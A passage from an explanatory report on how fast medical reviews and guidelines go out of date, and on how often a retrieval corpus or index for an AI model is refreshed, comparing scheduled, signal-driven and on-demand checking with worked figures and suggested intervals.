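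A more realistic estimate assumes that 7% of reviews are out of date at publication and that the rest go out of date at a rate of 0.113 a year, which keeps the median lifespan at 5.5 years. Updating every year then leaves about 12% of reviews out of date on average, twice the simple estimate, and updating every two years leaves about 17%. More frequent updates could not bring the average below 7% unless authors also shortened the delay between their last search and publication.

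A constant expiry rate fits COVID-19 recommendations less well. Their median time to expiry is 739 days, so at a constant rate three-quarters would expire within 1,478 days, but McFarlane and colleagues put that point at 781 days. Dividing the 954 updates and withdrawals by the 616,293 recommendation-days of observation gives a rate of 0.57 a year, compared with 0.34 from the median. At the higher rate, yearly refreshing leaves 24% of recommendations stale and monthly refreshing leaves 2.3%. For drug recommendations the two methods nearly agree, at 0.71 and 0.76 a year, so the figure of about 3% stale with monthly refreshing is more reliable.

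NICE's ordinary guidelines seem more likely to go out of date as they get older. If so, reviewers can check a new guideline less often than an old one.

### What refreshing a copy can't fix

The formula applies to two different jobs, updating reviews and refreshing an index. Reviewers have to keep up with new evidence, and the 5.5-year median measures how long that evidence takes to make a review out of date. Refreshing an index only picks up corrections that publishers have already made.

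To see how much difference this makes, let L be the average time a publisher takes to replace an outdated document. The average document is valid for 1/λ years and then outdated for L years, so each cycle lasts 1/λ + L. The copy in the index stays wrong for a further half a refresh interval, on average, after the publisher's correction. Its stale share is therefore about:

(L + T/2) / (1/λ + L)

With λ at 0.126, the average document is valid for 7.9 years.

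| Publisher's delay | Index refreshed yearly | Monthly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 7.3% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| One year | 17% | 12% | 11% |
| 3.5 years | 35% | 31% | 31% |

The last row uses the time the Preventive Services Task Force took to replace its aspirin advice after the 2018 trials. With a publisher that slow, refreshing the corpus daily instead of monthly barely reduces staleness. Adding a faster publisher or searching for update signals would reduce it much more. Most of this staleness would be missing evidence rather than wrong advice, because an update signal seldom overturns a review's conclusion.

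### The two-year rule

Cochrane's experience shows how hard a fixed schedule is to keep. According to Bastian and colleagues, the organization first expected authors to update every review at least once a year. In 2000 it judged this unsustainable and changed the interval to two years. In 2003, authors updated only 11.3% of the 1,532 reviews available at the end of 2002.

Bastian and colleagues followed the reviews that were updated that year. Of the 150 that authors were still maintaining at the end of 2018, only 20 had been updated in the previous two years, and 36 had not been updated in ten years. By the two-year standard, the typical review had been up to date for 44% of its published life. But the typical gap between updates was three years, which was short enough to keep most of the reviews current by Shojania's 5.5-year median.

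Shojania's group argued in 2007 against any blanket interval. Within two years, 23 of its 100 reviews had a signal that they needed updating, so a two-year rule would have reached them late. For the other 77, the first update would have found nothing important. A one-year rule would still have been too slow for 15 reviews and unnecessary for 85. The group thought watching for new evidence was a more promising way to find reviews that need an early update than relying on features of the original review.

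*Investing in updating* (French, McDonald and colleagues, 2005) compared 362 Cochrane reviews as they stood in 1998 and 2002. Review authors had updated 254 of them, but 117 of these updates added no new studies and only 23, about one in 11, changed the review's conclusion. The review authors chose which reviews to update, so the share could be different among the other 108.

Updating a review too often can also make it less accurate, for two reasons that French and colleagues describe. Trials with positive results tend to appear sooner than those with negative ones, so an early update of a review with few studies may overstate the benefit. Retesting the pooled result after every update also raises the chance of a false positive. If a treatment has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% level wrongly finds one 5% of the time. Testing after each of five equally large batches of data does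 so at least once about 14% of the time, and testing after each of ten batches about 19%.

Copying a page carries neither statistical risk. A corpus manager can therefore refresh an index far more often than reviewers should redo a review.

### Living reviews and current practice

In 2016 Cochrane moved towards updating reviews according to need, and its 2019 Handbook dropped the default update interval. Garner and colleagues, whose decision procedure accompanied the change, concluded that continually updating every review was not possible, sensible or feasible. In the Handbook chapter *Updating a review*, Cumpston and Flemyng (2023) tell authors to assess each review periodically, and give much the same grounds for updating as Garner's panel. Cochrane has also released a framework to help editors and authors decide on updates, according to its *For authors*.

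The alternative for fast-moving topics is a living systematic review, which authors commit to keeping continuously up to date. Cochrane (2022) described authors setting these up in some areas, and has since added the first chapter on them to its Handbook. De Silva and colleagues found that the living reviews on COVID-19 weren't always updated often.

Besides searching weekly for new evidence on COVID-19, NICE acted on events that a literature search can miss, such as a drug's withdrawal, a safety warning, a change in national policy, or data showing a shift in hospital admissions or deaths. McFarlane and colleagues suggest searching more often for some sections of a guideline than for others, for instance more often for the drug section than for the section on organizing services.

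The World Health Organization maintained a living guideline on COVID-19 drugs during the pandemic, but did not replace its 2015 advice on hepatitis B until 2024.

These changes make the status of a Cochrane review harder to tell from its web page. Cochrane used to withdraw some seriously outdated reviews, but it is phasing this out, and Bastian and colleagues expect that more outdated reviews will look current as a result. They also found that authors used to report searches that turned up nothing new as updates, but these searches are now less visible. An old review may therefore have been neglected or recently checked.

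### Dividing a limited number of checks

A search engine can't fetch every page as often as it changes, so its engineers have to decide which pages to fetch most often. Cho and Garcia-Molina showed that fetching all pages equally often works better than fetching the fastest-changing pages most often.

In their example, a crawler can make only one fetch a day and must choose between a page that changes nine times a day and one that changes once a day. Suppose it fetches the slow page at midday. There is a 50% chance that the page has already changed, in which case the new copy stays correct for the remaining half of the day. The expected gain is a quarter of a day, or six hours, of having a correct copy. The fast page changes once in every ninth of a day, so a new copy soon goes out of date and the same reasoning gives an expected gain of only 40 minutes.

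In a larger example, five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day respectively, and the crawler can make five fetches a day in total. The table shows three ways to divide the fetches among the pages. The last column gives the average share of copies that match their source, calculated with Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula.

| Method | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 | Page 4 | Page 5 | Copies that are current |
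|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 36.5% |
| In proportion to change | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 31.7% |
| Best possible | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0 | 37.4% |

The best method for limiting how many copies are out of date never fetches the fastest-changing page, but it is only slightly better than fetching every page equally often. If the goal is to limit how long copies have been out of date as well as how many are, the best allocation fetches the fastest-changing page slightly more often than the others (1.09 times a day, against 0.84 for the slowest).

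Cho and Garcia-Molina treated all pages as equally important. *Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling* (Azar, Horvitz and colleagues, 2018) also takes into account demand, meaning how often users request each page. Its method divides each page's demand by its rate of change and never fetches pages whose ratio is below a cutoff. In the two-page example, the slow page gets every fetch if demand is equal. If users request the fast page four times as often as the slow one, the fast page gets 43% of the fetches. Azar and colleagues suggest that a system could keep a small store of pages that are sure to be current and serve everything else more slowly, for example by a live fetch.

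Medical documents change much more slowly than a typical crawler can fetch them, so each can be checked many times between changes. In that case, the best number of checks is roughly proportional to the square root of the product of demand and rate of change. COVID-19 drug recommendations expired about six times as fast as reviews go out of date, so with equal demand they should get about 2.4 times as many checks. If a corpus had equal numbers of both and averaged one check a month per document, the stale share would be about 1.6% with this allocation and 1.8% if every document were checked monthly, so the simpler schedule would lose very little.

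Singh and colleagues tested fixed update schedules on a simulated company database. They refreshed user and licence records daily, prices weekly and contract terms every 30 days, then asked an assistant 180 questions. When the stored data had been in use for 28 days, stale data caused four wrong answers with the scheduled refreshes and 45 without them. Overall accuracy was 65.0% with the refreshes and 36.7% without. When the stored data was only a day old, stale data caused seven wrong answers with or without the schedule.

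All four stale answers under the 28-day schedule came from the weekly price data. The contract terms were 29 days old but caused none, because contracts seldom changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that exposure to staleness depends on the rate of change multiplied by the refresh interval, the λT in the formula. The counts are small and come from one model answering questions about invented data.

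### Waiting for a signal

Refreshing pages on a schedule wastes many visits. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* cites an estimate that up to 53% of major search engines' crawling traffic goes to pages that haven't changed. Many websites publish a sitemap, a file that lists their pages and can give the date each one last changed. A crawler could use these dates to skip unchanged pages.

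The change signals are often wrong. Google researchers examined pages whose sitemaps an earlier study had treated as perfect. Fewer than one in five signals came with a real change, and fewer than half of the changes came with a signal. This is partly because people disagree about what counts as a change, since a site may report a corrected typo or a new advertisement.

The researchers' formula combines imperfect signals with the time since the last fetch:

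probability that the copy is current = e^(−αt) × q^n

Here t is the time since the last fetch, α is the rate of changes that come without a signal, n is the number of signals since that fetch, and q is the share of signals that are false. Suppose a page changes every 100 days on average, half of its changes come with a signal, and four out of five signals are false. If no signal arrives in the 30 days after a fetch, the copy has an 86% chance of still being current. One signal in that time lowers the chance to 69%, as much as another 45 days without a signal would.

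Signals of change can save work even when most are false alarms. For example, refreshing 1,000 reviews once a year leaves 6% stale. If half of all changes come with a signal and only one signal in five is real, acting on every signal adds about 315 checks a year and cuts the stale share to about 3%. Refreshing every review twice a year gives the same result but adds 1,000 checks. The yearly refresh is still needed to catch changes that come without a signal.

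For reviews of medical evidence, the signals are new trials and safety warnings, which surveillance methods look for. RAND's limited searches were good at identifying conclusions that were still valid, so a reviewer can use them to postpone most full updates.

### Checking when a question arrives

An assistant can also check whether a document has changed when a user's question needs it. Web servers support a form of this check that uses little data. The assistant's software sends back the date or code it saved with its copy, and if the page hasn't changed, the server replies "not modified" instead of resending it.

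This works less well in practice. Mansoor and colleagues assumed in their simulations that each check would take 150 milliseconds, but on the live web it took 565 milliseconds on average, and only 11.3% of servers gave the "not modified" reply. They concluded that a cache saves more by estimating when it can safely skip the check. Someone who runs a medical corpus with a few dozen publishers is in a better position because they can find out which sites give reliable replies.

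An option that takes less computation is to give each entry an expiry time and refresh it only if a question needs it after that time. *Evolve* (Hovagimian, 2026) describes such a system. A large "teacher" model writes short encyclopedia-style articles, which a small model uses to answer questions. The teacher also sets each article's lifetime, from minutes for live prices to a year for stable facts. If a question retrieves an expired article, the teacher rewrites it before the small model answers, and it can shorten the lifetime if the topic has started changing faster.

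The weakness is that another model writes the new version. Unless this teacher model can search current sources, rewriting an article may update its date but not its content. Hovagimian's evaluation measures accuracy and the number of calls to the teacher, not how many answers are out of date. A system that uses this approach for documents should fetch the publisher's page instead of asking a teacher model for a new version.

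Whichever version a developer chooses, ordinary software should trigger the check, because a model that controls when to search may not search. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, did not use its search tool on thousands of programming tasks.

### Comparing the policies

Retraining is the slowest way to update an assistant, and the assistant's operator usually has no control over it. If a model comes out five months after its training cutoff and stays in service for a year, an average of about 11% of what it learned from reviews would be out of date during that year, at the rate for reviews. The share would probably be higher, because training data is biased towards older findings. Singh and colleagues also cite a test based on real-world events, in which both retrieval and further training had trouble staying consistent over time as facts changed.

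The next table applies each policy to 1,000 reviews that go out of date at a rate of 0.126 a year. It assumes that users ask about each review once a year on average, at random times, and that publishers correct their pages immediately. The signals have the same error rates as in the previous example.

| Policy | Checks per year | Answers from stale text |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh everything yearly | 1,000 | 6% |
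| Refresh everything monthly | 12,000 | 0.5% |
| Refresh yearly and after every signal | about 1,315 | 3% |
| Refresh when a question needs a copy over a year old | 500 | 3% |
| Check for every question | 1,000 | 0% |
| Rely on a model retrained yearly | None | 11% or more |

Checking for every question works best here because questions are rare. If users asked about each review 100 times a year, this would take 100,000 checks, and monthly refreshing would take far fewer. A large service could refresh popular documents monthly and check the others live. The zero in the table covers only the delay in copying, because live checks can't correct a page that the publisher has left out of date.

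### Suggested intervals

The next table suggests an update interval for each type of content and its basis. "Measured" means that a study tested the interval or one close to it, and "derived" means that the interval comes from a formula and a measured lifetime. The other intervals are judgements. For copied documents, the derived figures cover only the delay in copying.

| Content | How often to update | Basis |
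|---|---|---|
| Traffic and weather | Fetch for every question | Judgement, since nobody could measure the rate of change |
| Live scores and prices | Reuse an answer for up to 18 minutes | Derived from a three-hour half-life and a 10% limit on risk |
| Company user and licence records | Daily | Measured in a simulation, with no stale answers to 180 questions |
| Company price lists | More than once a week | Measured in the same simulation, where weekly refreshing left four stale answers |
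| Retraction lists and drug-safety alerts | Daily | Judgement, because checks are cheap and errors can be serious |
| Copies of drug recommendations in a fast-moving field | Weekly | Derived, with 0.7% stale compared with 3% for monthly refreshing |
| Copies of other guidelines and reviews | Monthly | Derived, with about 0.5% stale |
| Search for new evidence on a typical review | Yearly | Measured, but only in ten reviews that researchers rechecked after six months |
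| Search for new evidence on a cardiovascular review | Every six months | Derived, with the same 6% stale as yearly searches for other reviews |
| Legislation | When an amendment takes effect | Judgement |
| Software documentation | At every release | Judgement |
| The model | When a tested replacement has more recent knowledge | Judgement |

A team with records of its own corpus can replace the derived intervals with better ones. It can estimate λ by dividing the number of meaningful changes by the total time it has observed its documents, including those that never changed. If 2,000 documents had 70 changes in six months, the rate is 70 changes in 1,000 document-years, or 0.07 per document per year. Keeping the stale share at 0.5% would then require a refresh about every 52 days. The team should count failed downloads separately, not as unchanged pages.
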